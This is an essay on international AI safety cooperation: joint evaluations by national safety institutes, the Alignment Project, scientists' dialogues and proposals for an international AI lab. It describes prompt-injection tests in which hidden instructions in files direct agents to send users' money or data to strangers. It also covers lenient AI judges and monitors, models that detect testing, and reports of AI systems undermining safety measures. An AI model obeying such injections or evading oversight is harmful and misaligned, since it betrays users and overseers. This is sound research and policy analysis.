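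The members work by consensus, which they reach easily on principles that hardly anyone would dispute, but much more slowly on the details that make two tests comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points they agreed on in San Diego. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and report enough for others to repeat it. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, so they listed that as an open question, along with how much evaluators should keep secret.

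### One model and three scores

The network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, showed how much those details matter. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download. They used old public tests that leading models had largely mastered, because they wanted to check their methods rather than learn anything new about the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

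| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |

All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem, and two of them used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points. When they compared code and transcripts, they found their programs gave the model different amounts of space for its working and extracted its final answer from the text in different ways. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once the teams fixed this, and an institute working alone could easily have published the lower figure.

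The gap in reading comprehension had another cause. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. Neither approach was wrong, since the American one came closer to measuring the best the model could do and the other came closer to measuring what it does with little help. But if governments had agreed to act when a model scored 80, this model would have reached that threshold only in the American test. Any international threshold for dangerous abilities would have the same problem unless it specified how hard testers must try to get the model's best performance.

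### Safeguards in ten languages

The American institute did not take part in the next two exercises. In the first, published in 2025, institutes from eight countries and the EU examined whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are also downloadable, in ten languages from Cantonese to Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests. Each institute then had people judge the answers in the languages its staff knew.

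Reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. They were weakest against trickery, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

The Canadian team found that translation could also make a test meaningless. One prompt about infringing copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A single institute would struggle to catch such problems in ten languages, so this work benefits from having many countries involved.

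### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, which matter more for control. Singapore led one part on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led another on cyberattacks. The network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part of the joint testing, in which agents had 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third set was ambiguous or risky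 in a way the user had not noticed. For example, one of several tweets the agent had to post might contain a password.

The tests with hidden instructions come closest to testing control in the broad sense, because they show whether an agent keeps working for its user when someone else tries to take it over. None of the three exercises tested whether a model would resist being shut down or try to evade a monitor.

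One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The pass rate measures competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The French team concluded that the pass rate was very hard to interpret and that each type of task needed its own score.

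The Canadian team found a clear example of this in Farsi. Hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, and the team found that this was because the agents were worse at carrying them out, not because they had better safeguards. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. METR similarly attributed the low risk of Anthropic's models mainly to what they could not yet do.

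### AI models as judges

In both exercises the institutes also used AI models to judge the results, and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. In the test of ten languages, the AI judge's verdicts differed from the reviewers' on almost 19% of the answers in Japanese and on more than 5% in six of the languages. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had treated the warning as enough.

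Agents were harder to judge. Seah and colleagues report that the better of two judges disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they rated a request for an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless.

These results matter for control because AI monitors do a similar job to the judges. But the judges were general-purpose models with no special training for the task, and the weaker one officially supported only English, so a purpose-built monitor should do better. People also disagreed with each other about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

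### What the cyberattack tests taught

For the part on cyberattacks, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly released models on 119 hacking puzzles. They changed one setting at a time, and most changes had little effect on the score. Doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model often stopped early without solving the puzzle, while the other used up its tokens without making progress.

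The researchers found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved the puzzles another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. Underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer may use a low score to argue that the model is safe to release.

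Results also varied a great deal between attempts. One model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set in some attempts but failed them in others. Repeating each puzzle five times reduced the uncertainty considerably, but repeating it ten times reduced it little further. Singapore's tests of agents used only one run for each model and language, so small differences between languages mean little.

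The published results are not entirely reliable either. According to the statistical analysis, the first model got worse as the researchers raised its temperature, which controls how random its output is, while the second was unaffected. But Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their list of main findings.

### From joint tests to guidance

The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document explains to independent evaluators how to choose tests, make them comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and find errors. The joint tests had run into problems in these areas.

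This document came 20 months after the first test. At the pace the UN panel cites, the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled in length three to five times in that period. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, but evaluators need that advice now, because agents have already caused the incidents that governments worry about.

### The Alignment Project

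AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025. It is the closest thing to an international research programme on AI control, because it funds new research that several governments support.

*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official notice for applicants, sets researchers two main questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. The first is control in the narrow sense, and the second is alignment.

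The fund started with just over £15 million. An early comment, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, said that this did not seem huge and that the research agenda was surprisingly broad and theoretical, with subjects such as game theory and cognitive science. The breadth is well justified, because a theoretical result about when a weaker overseer can trust a stronger system could outlast any technique designed for today's models. But theory can take years to become useful to developers.

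The total has since grown to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* names 16 funders:

- public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, including their three AI institutes;
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services;
- research organisations, charities and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Safe AI Fund.

Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power, which matters because many universities cannot afford large experiments. When the project launched, the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits would be available. AISI researchers advise the projects, and private investors may back work that could become a business.

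Applicants had six weeks to respond to the first call, which closed on 10 September 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. They first submitted a short expression of interest, and those shortlisted then wrote a full application. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It announced 60 grants, spread across eight countries according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Roughly one applicant in 13 therefore received a grant, averaging about £450,000. The number of applications suggests that the field lacks money as well as ideas, although many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

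The project's website lists no results so far, which is unsurprising because most of the research has probably been under way for a year at most. The fund's future is a bigger concern. Government Technology reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but according to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't build a career on a single round, and a university will hesitate to hire permanent staff for work that may lose its funding in two years.

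### Company money

OpenAI contributes £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, the company said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, and AISI oversees the selection. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might make them less impartial.

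There is a good case for taking money from AI companies. They profit from the technology that makes the research necessary, and they will benefit from any method that works. If they paid nothing, taxpayers would be funding their safety research for them. A common fund also lets companies share the cost of work that they and their rivals can use.

But AISI also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It needs their permission to do this, and it now needs their money to keep the fund at its present size. A company could have some influence without interfering with any grant, because AISI would know that it could lose both the permission and the money in a serious quarrel. The fund could reduce this risk by asking companies to commit money several years in advance, with no right to withdraw it. It could also publish reviewers' scores, so that outsiders could check whether proposals on uncomfortable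 subjects scored badly.

### Shared methods and shared money

The network is cheap to run in this form because each institute contributes its own staff, much as countries do in the World Climate Research Programme. Unlike the climate scientists, the institutes have mostly run their tests on one or two models, to learn about their own methods. This groundwork is useful because if two institutes disagree about whether a monitor works, they need to know that the difference does not come from their software.

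The network can identify gaps in the research but does not fill them. For example, it can establish that people and AI judges disagree about agents, but somebody then has to develop a better judge. The Alignment Project can pay for that work. The project does not need consensus, so a few willing governments could start without the others. Only three of the network's ten members help to fund it. The rest can use the published research without paying, as the economics of public goods would predict.

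Joint testing and the Alignment Project would work well together. A team with a grant could develop a method for monitoring agents, and institutes in several countries could then test it in their own languages and on different models. AISI is well placed to arrange this, since it runs the fund and the UK coordinates the network. But both therefore depend heavily on one national institute.

### The American block on British testing

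In September 2026, that institute lost early access to some of the models it most needed to test. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), published on 9 September, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left it out of such tests. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

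The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

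The security argument has some merit, because a government will want to repair its own systems before anyone else has a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. But a foreign institute needs time too. If the American review lasted until just before release, AISI couldn't test the model until then, and the company would have little chance to act on what AISI found. If several governments each insisted on going first, the wait could become longer than the usual gap between models.

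On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Rozen (2026) saw this as a sign of a softer approach to international work on AI safety in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Two days later, Reuters stated in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* that the administration had lifted the block. AISI regained early access to Anthropic's models, since its December results include tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

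The block lasted about a month, and AISI then resumed its work. But a single request from Washington had been enough to keep it from testing at least one important model before release, even though AISI is the world's best-funded government AI body, according to Bloomberg, and comes from one of America's closest allies. The White House did not need a new law, and AISI had no legal right to object, because companies had always given it access voluntarily. Both countries belonged to the network throughout, but its work covers methods and gives members no right of access to anyone's models.

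A British access law would only partly solve this. It could require companies to let AISI test a model before selling it in the UK, but the US government might prohibit them from giving that access. A company facing both rules would probably obey its home government and release the model in Britain later or not at all. A reliable arrangement would need the consent of the US government as well as the companies.

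The Alignment Project was much less exposed. The request concerned new models before release, so grant holders working on mathematics or on models that anyone can download could carry on as before. Researchers who needed the newest closed models would have had to wait. A programme can protect part of its work from such disputes by funding theory and experiments on open models, but it would still need closed models for some research. AISI's finding that recent models are harder to monitor, for example, came from testing closed models.

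### A network without China

China is not a member of the network or a funder of the Alignment Project. When the network began, it was unclear whom its members could have invited from China. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it and could not tell whether its listed projects were new or work its members would have done anyway.

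The institutes tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese, but the models they named in the first two exercises came from American and French companies. They could test Chinese models without China's help if the developers release them for anyone to download. They would need a partner in China to compare methods with Chinese evaluators, or to learn about closed models and incidents inside Chinese companies.

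Measurement may be one of the easier subjects to share with a rival, because the network's guidance is already public and agreeing on how to score tests does not reveal how to build a better model. But including China could drive the US out of the network, at a time when the White House has hesitated to let even British officials see new American models. Chinese and Western institutes could avoid that risk by running a separate joint test on an openly available model. The network jointly tested such a model in 2024.

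## University research and the scientists' dialogues

China has no institute in the governments' testing network, but Chinese and Western academics have met to discuss AI control since 2023. They have agreed on research priorities and proposed a way to fund them. Universities train many of the people who do this research, and they employ scientists whose jobs don't depend on selling a model. But most universities lack frontier models of their own and the money to build them.

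### Berkeley, Montreal and Beijing

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, with about $5.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The center has affiliates at several other universities and aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", according to its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

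Russell's group studies machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of leaving its owner 10 points better off and a 40% chance of leaving her 10 points worse off. If it goes ahead, she gains 2 points on average, and if it switches itself off, she gains nothing. But if it lets her decide, and she can tell a good plan from a bad one, she gains 6 points on average because she stops the bad ones. A robot that wants what its owner wants, and is unsure what that is, therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The reason weakens if she makes mistakes. If she misjudges more than 40% of plans, the robot would serve her better by going ahead without asking her.

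This theory is useful and took almost no compute to produce. But it describes an idealised machine, and developers do not yet know how to build that kind of uncertainty into a frontier model.

Mila, the AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is much larger. It has more than 1,000 researchers, though most work on other subjects. In June 2025 Bengio launched a separate nonprofit, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors. LawZero aims to build an AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could estimate how likely an agent's next step is to cause harm, and block the step if the risk were too high. Today's monitors are often models similar to the agents they watch, so they may share the agents' faults.

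LawZero may need a model close to the frontier, because a guard has to understand a plan nearly as well as the agent that made it. $30 million would buy roughly 650 chips at the prices that the Centre for Future Generations used for Europe's AI factories.

At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xue Lan leads an institute on the international governance of AI, and Minlie Huang's group builds safety tests. In December 2024 Huang's group released Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases for AI agents. None of the 16 agents the group tested scored above 60% for safety. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is also chief scientist of Zhipu AI, which builds some of China's leading models. Some Western academics also hold posts at both a university and a company. Sam Bowman, for example, has worked at New York University and Anthropic. Researchers with both kinds of post have access to models that their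 colleagues lack, but they are less independent when they assess those models.

### The gap between universities and companies

Companies build nearly all the leading models, so academics mostly study models they did not build. The nonprofit FAR.AI exists partly because of this gap. It takes on research that needs too many resources for a university but is not yet ready for a company to commercialise.

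Models that anyone can download help university researchers a good deal. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A doctoral student can look inside an open model and retrain it, which few outsiders can do with a closed one. A model that is several months behind is good enough for many questions, such as how to detect a hidden instruction, but not for problems that appear only in the newest models. AISI's researchers showed how much mathematics OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without writing out its working, which they could do only because the model was available to them.

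Pay is a harder problem for universities than access to models, because they can download models but have to hire researchers. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta replied that only a few senior people received offers near that size. One such bonus would have paid for LawZero's launch three times over. Grants like those of the Alignment Project can pay a university team for a year or two, but they can't match such offers.

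Theoretical research used not to depend on AI companies, since a mathematician needed only paper and time, but that is changing. In a declaration that Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarised in June, mathematicians expressed fears that they will soon need the latest company models and expensive compute to produce competitive results, and that commercial interests will come to decide which questions mathematicians study. Much of the university work on control is theoretical. If the fastest way to prove a theorem about overseeing AI is to ask a company's best model, academics will depend on the companies for theory too.

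### Four dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio and Russell convened the first dialogue with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series.

The 19 people who signed the first statement, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They called on governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion, and also wanted a global network of institutions devoted to safety research. A company with a research budget of £900 million would need to spend at least £300 million on safety to meet this request, which is 11 times what the Alignment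 Project has raised in total.

A fixed share is easy to remember but hard to audit, because a company could count a project entirely as safety work even if it also improves the company's product. Casper and Mindermann found in July 2026 that investment in making AI more capable was still outpacing work on safety.

At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. This gave the scientists a channel to the Chinese government that the governments' testing network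 lacks.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. Its participants concluded that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. They asked for safety checks by developers before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The last of these is a request for control research, but it came without a funding plan, which the scientists had offered ten months earlier in Venice.

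### The Venice funds

The participants in the third dialogue, in September 2024, wanted to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three main proposals:

- agreements and institutions to prepare states for AI emergencies;
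- a framework under which developers would have to give stronger assurances that their models are safe;
- independent research on safety and on ways to verify claims about it.

The scientists proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for the research. States, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and the funds would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. None of the 2026 calls includes anything comparable.

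The same funds should also pay for research on verification, because rivals will not rely on each other's word. Suppose a Chinese company reports that its new model failed every test of hacking ability. An American official would want to know whether the company ran the tests, and whether it ran them on the model it sells. The company would not hand over the model to prove it. Researchers would have to invent a way to check both points without revealing anything else, perhaps using chips that keep a tamper-proof record of what runs on them.

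Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with contributing to several treaties. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting and so has an interest in the flattering comparison, but the comparison is still useful. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. If AI follows the same course, governments will agree first on what their scientists can verify.

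The campaign for red lines grew into the global call of 2025, which has not yet produced an agreement. The September 2026 appeal by heads of government echoes the proposed emergency plans.

The Alignment Project began ten months after Venice and has a similar mix of public and private funders, but it is very small by the Venice standard. If one large company spends £50 billion a year on AI, 1% of that is £500 million, about 18 times the project's £27 million. The project also has no Chinese funder, although the Venice scientists wanted a fund that both sides could trust.

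Governments still need the verification research. In July 2026, company employees requested tools for slowing AI down, and those tools would probably depend on this research.

### How scientists wrote the Singapore Consensus

The dialogues are small meetings of eminent people. The Singapore Consensus came from a wider group, but six of the eight scientists who planned the first Singapore conference, in April 2025, had signed at least one of the dialogues' statements.

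Song and colleagues began with the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen research agendas, including those of AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sent a draft to all the participants, discussed it at a one-day conference on 26 April, revised it over several rounds and published it on 8 May. The participants contributed as individuals, so it does not bind their employers.

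The agenda has three areas. The first is assessing risk, which includes better measurement and secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it. Better measurement is commercially attractive because engineers can leave a smaller safety margin when they can estimate a risk more precisely. The second area is building systems that are trustworthy from the start, by specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that and verifying that it does. The third is controlling systems already in use.

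The boundary between the last two areas depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of a safer system if the developer treats the model and filter as one product, but it is a control if the developer treats the filter as something outside the model. A funder that paid for only one of the areas could therefore end up in disputes about which area a project belongs to.

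### What competitors gain by sharing

Song and colleagues argued that developers have an interest in sharing some safety work because it gives them little competitive edge and protects everyone. They suggested sharing risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, and some verification methods. They reasoned that no company or country benefits from AI accidents, because these would harm everyone.

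That argument is a little too simple, because when one company's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may well move to a rival. In Casper and Mindermann's better version, a few notorious incidents anywhere could put the public off the technology altogether. A rival would then gain a larger share of a smaller market. Whether it benefited overall would depend on how bad the incident was, so the argument is strongest for the disasters that control research is meant to prevent.

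The 2025 paper defined shareable work as work that developers would find it in their self-interest to share widely. The 2026 paper is also more cautious here, defining it as work on which developers face "minimal downside risks in collaborating", although it still suggests that self-interest may be enough for risk thresholds. This difference affects funding, because a company that benefits from sharing may pay for the research itself, whereas one that is merely not harmed by sharing will publish what it already has and wait for someone else to pay for the rest.

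### The second edition

More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the second Singapore meeting, in May 2026, and the new agenda appeared in July. In 2025 the Chinese participants came mostly from universities and research institutes. In 2026 staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group also contributed, as did staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. Few other documents on AI safety have had contributors from so many of the companies that would have to act on them.

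Societal resilience, previously a small part of the control chapter, became a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It covers preparing for failures and responding to them, for example by repairing vulnerable software faster. Making it a separate area is sensible, but it also means that control research competes with one more area for the same money.

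The paper's main concerns about control are models that can tell when they are being tested and developers that use AI to oversee other AI inside the company. If one model checks another and a third checks the checker, the people nominally in charge may no longer understand the arrangement. The paper calls for research on how to verify that the supervising models can be trusted. It also lists systems without goals of their own as possible guardrails for agents, and LawZero is trying to build such systems.

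### An agenda without a budget

A research agenda can influence scientists even if it comes with no funding. A student choosing a thesis topic can see what senior researchers think is important, and a grant-maker can use its list of priorities. It may matter most to researchers in China and the United States who want to work on the same problem, because they can show a university that is nervous about such work that leading scientists in both countries have called for it.

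It is hard to tell how much the Singapore Consensus has changed what anyone does, because its first authors assembled it partly from the priorities of AISI and the big companies, which already fund much of the field. When AISI later funds research on monitoring, it may be acting on the consensus or on a priority it already had.

The agenda is also too broad to settle funding choices. In 2026 its authors sorted their priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, and called three groups critical. A funder with £27 million could not learn from this whether the next million should go to interpretability or to better monitors. The World Climate Research Programme also has little money of its own, but it gets research groups to run common experiments, which is a much stronger form of coordination than agreeing that a subject is important.

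An unfunded agenda has the least effect on work that no single team can do. Secure facilities for outside testers were on the list in 2025 and again in 2026. A university cannot build one alone, because such a facility needs the companies' models and probably a lot of money. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Even a fully funded research programme would have made little difference to those incidents.

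### The appeal to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. According to Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026), they asked the Society to recognise publicly that AI's progress was an emergency, and to use its authority to persuade the government and the media of this. Almost 200 researchers had signed within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and another 500 mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter.

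The Fellows cited evidence from mathematics, writing that in three months the leading models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open problems at the forefront of research. Ben Green of Oxford explained the letter's purpose on the blog of his fellow mathematician Terence Tao. He argued that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" how fast it is moving (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*).

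The signatories declared in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. That excluded Tao, a fellow who supports the letter but has worked with the industry. Such independence makes a warning more credible, but it leaves out some of the people who know the models best.

Mathematicians are well placed to judge what AI can do, but they have no special knowledge of whether it will obey, since a model's ability to prove theorems does not show whether it would resist being switched off. Their evidence matters for control mainly because faster progress leaves researchers less time to find out whether AI will obey.

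The Society responded with a conference on 29 October. About 300 people attended at its London headquarters and another 700 joined online, but Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that a conference was quite what the signatories had in mind. Green, who convened the meeting with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, opened it with a warning about mathematics: "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. The Society's report of 16 November also concerned how AI affects the way mathematicians carry out, understand and share research, judging by the passage quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on a personal blog.

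Learned societies are more comfortable discussing their own disciplines than declaring emergencies. But the Royal Society also pays for research fellowships, some lasting years longer than a typical project grant. Its fellows could ask it to fund posts in AI control, which would give young researchers a reason to stay in a university.

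## Designs for a single international AI safety laboratory

An international laboratory might be able to build the secure testing facilities that the Singapore scientists want and no university can build alone. Researchers have published designs for such a laboratory since 2023. Under some of these designs, it would also take over the development of advanced AI.

Ho and colleagues sketched an AI Safety Project that would do only safety research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that does most valuable work better than people. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (December 2024), Miles Brundage called for a "CERN for AI" in which companies and countries would gradually merge their frontier work. Brundage, who had left OpenAI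 by then, had earlier helped write the AI Safety Project proposal.

| | AI Safety Project | MAGIC | "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | governments such as the US and UK, frontier companies, civil society groups | the US, China and a coalition of supporting countries | the US, close allies, countries vital to chipmaking, willing companies |
| What it would build | safety methods, but no frontier models | advanced AI with new, safer designs | secure data centres, then AI well beyond human ability |
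| Powers | whatever access companies grant by agreement | a monopoly, backed by limits on everyone else's training | none over outsiders at first |
| Private companies | carry on as before | stop training above a set limit | pool staff, chips and eventually their secret methods |

### Safety research on borrowed models

The AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers, engineers and a large supply of compute. It would not have to be a treaty body, because Ho and colleagues also wanted to use the expertise of companies and civil society. Membership would widen over time so that developers around the world took its results seriously. The project would publish its safety findings but could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members, which would give countries a reason to join.

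The proposal's weak point is access to models. A company that lets outsiders study a model closely risks having them copy the weights or work out how to rebuild it. Even ordinary access carries some risk, since a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. Four of the proposal's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how reluctant companies might be to grant access.

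They suggested giving each project only the access it needs. Researchers can develop many tests by sending a model questions, as business customers do. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but they may not need those of the latest and most sensitive models. This division is sensible but suits today's problems less well than those of 2023, because researchers cannot use an older model to learn how the newest models reason when they don't write their reasoning out.

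### A monopoly on advanced AI

MAGIC would avoid the problem of access by building its own models. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Governments would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, and later by tracking advanced chips.

Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones with predictable limits. They would move on to stronger systems only after proving these safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer designs would carry a "safety tax" and lose to ordinary models in open competition, which the ban is largely meant to prevent.

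*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) added a second, lower limit on training, below which companies could carry on freely. Between the two limits, a company would have to give a regulator positive evidence that a system was safe before developing it. Most commercial uses of AI, such as detecting cancer, would be unaffected. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model from use, and regulators would hold drills to see how long this took. Governments could adopt the drills without the rest of the plan.

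MAGIC's staff would face monitoring of their private lives, prison for revealing secrets and a ban on similar work after they left. These conditions might put off the researchers it needs most, although its monopoly would leave them few other places to work.

Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

### A gradual merger

Brundage starts from existing companies. His coalition would first develop secure chips and data centres, because if companies pooled their best ideas before they could protect them, thieves could steal them all at once. He observes that today's AI data centres are either large or secure, but not both.

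The companies would then test one another's models and let outside scientists do interpretability research on the best ones in a secure setting. Before each increase in capability, they would consult the public and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine chips, engineers and methods to build systems far beyond human ability only after these steps. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of those systems.

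The early steps would be valuable for AI control even if the coalition never reached the later ones. For example, companies can test each other's models without merging. The later steps are much more dangerous, and Brundage expects AI to advance faster once the companies pool resources to build it. Chips that had been running automated safety research would be used to make models more capable. A government that joined for the safety research could end up helping to build superintelligence sooner. He replies that a project with a long lead can stop when something looks wrong, while a company with rivals close behind feels it can't.

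Brundage came to think that the biggest obstacle to the idea was the lack of a detailed plan. He had earlier told a student that it was controversial because of the interests it might threaten, but later decided that this answer was wrong. A detailed plan would have to address doubts about feasibility and give companies and countries reasons to take part. His own sketch, of about 10,000 words, does not settle who could sell the laboratory's inventions or what to do about military uses. Companies would want to know both before handing over their most valuable secrets. They would probably also need special permission under competition law.

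The Centre for Future Generations' European design says more about governance, but its founding members would not include the United States.

### Votes and kill switches

The research organisation Forethought has worked out in more detail who would make the decisions. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer match than CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

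Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into a model or whether to release it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five others.

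Forethought's proposal adds technical safeguards to voting. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six founders' consent.

The project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to build the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training elsewhere. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought would accept in return for more power to slow down at the dangerous moments. Governments that mainly worry that control research is already behind may not like this trade-off.

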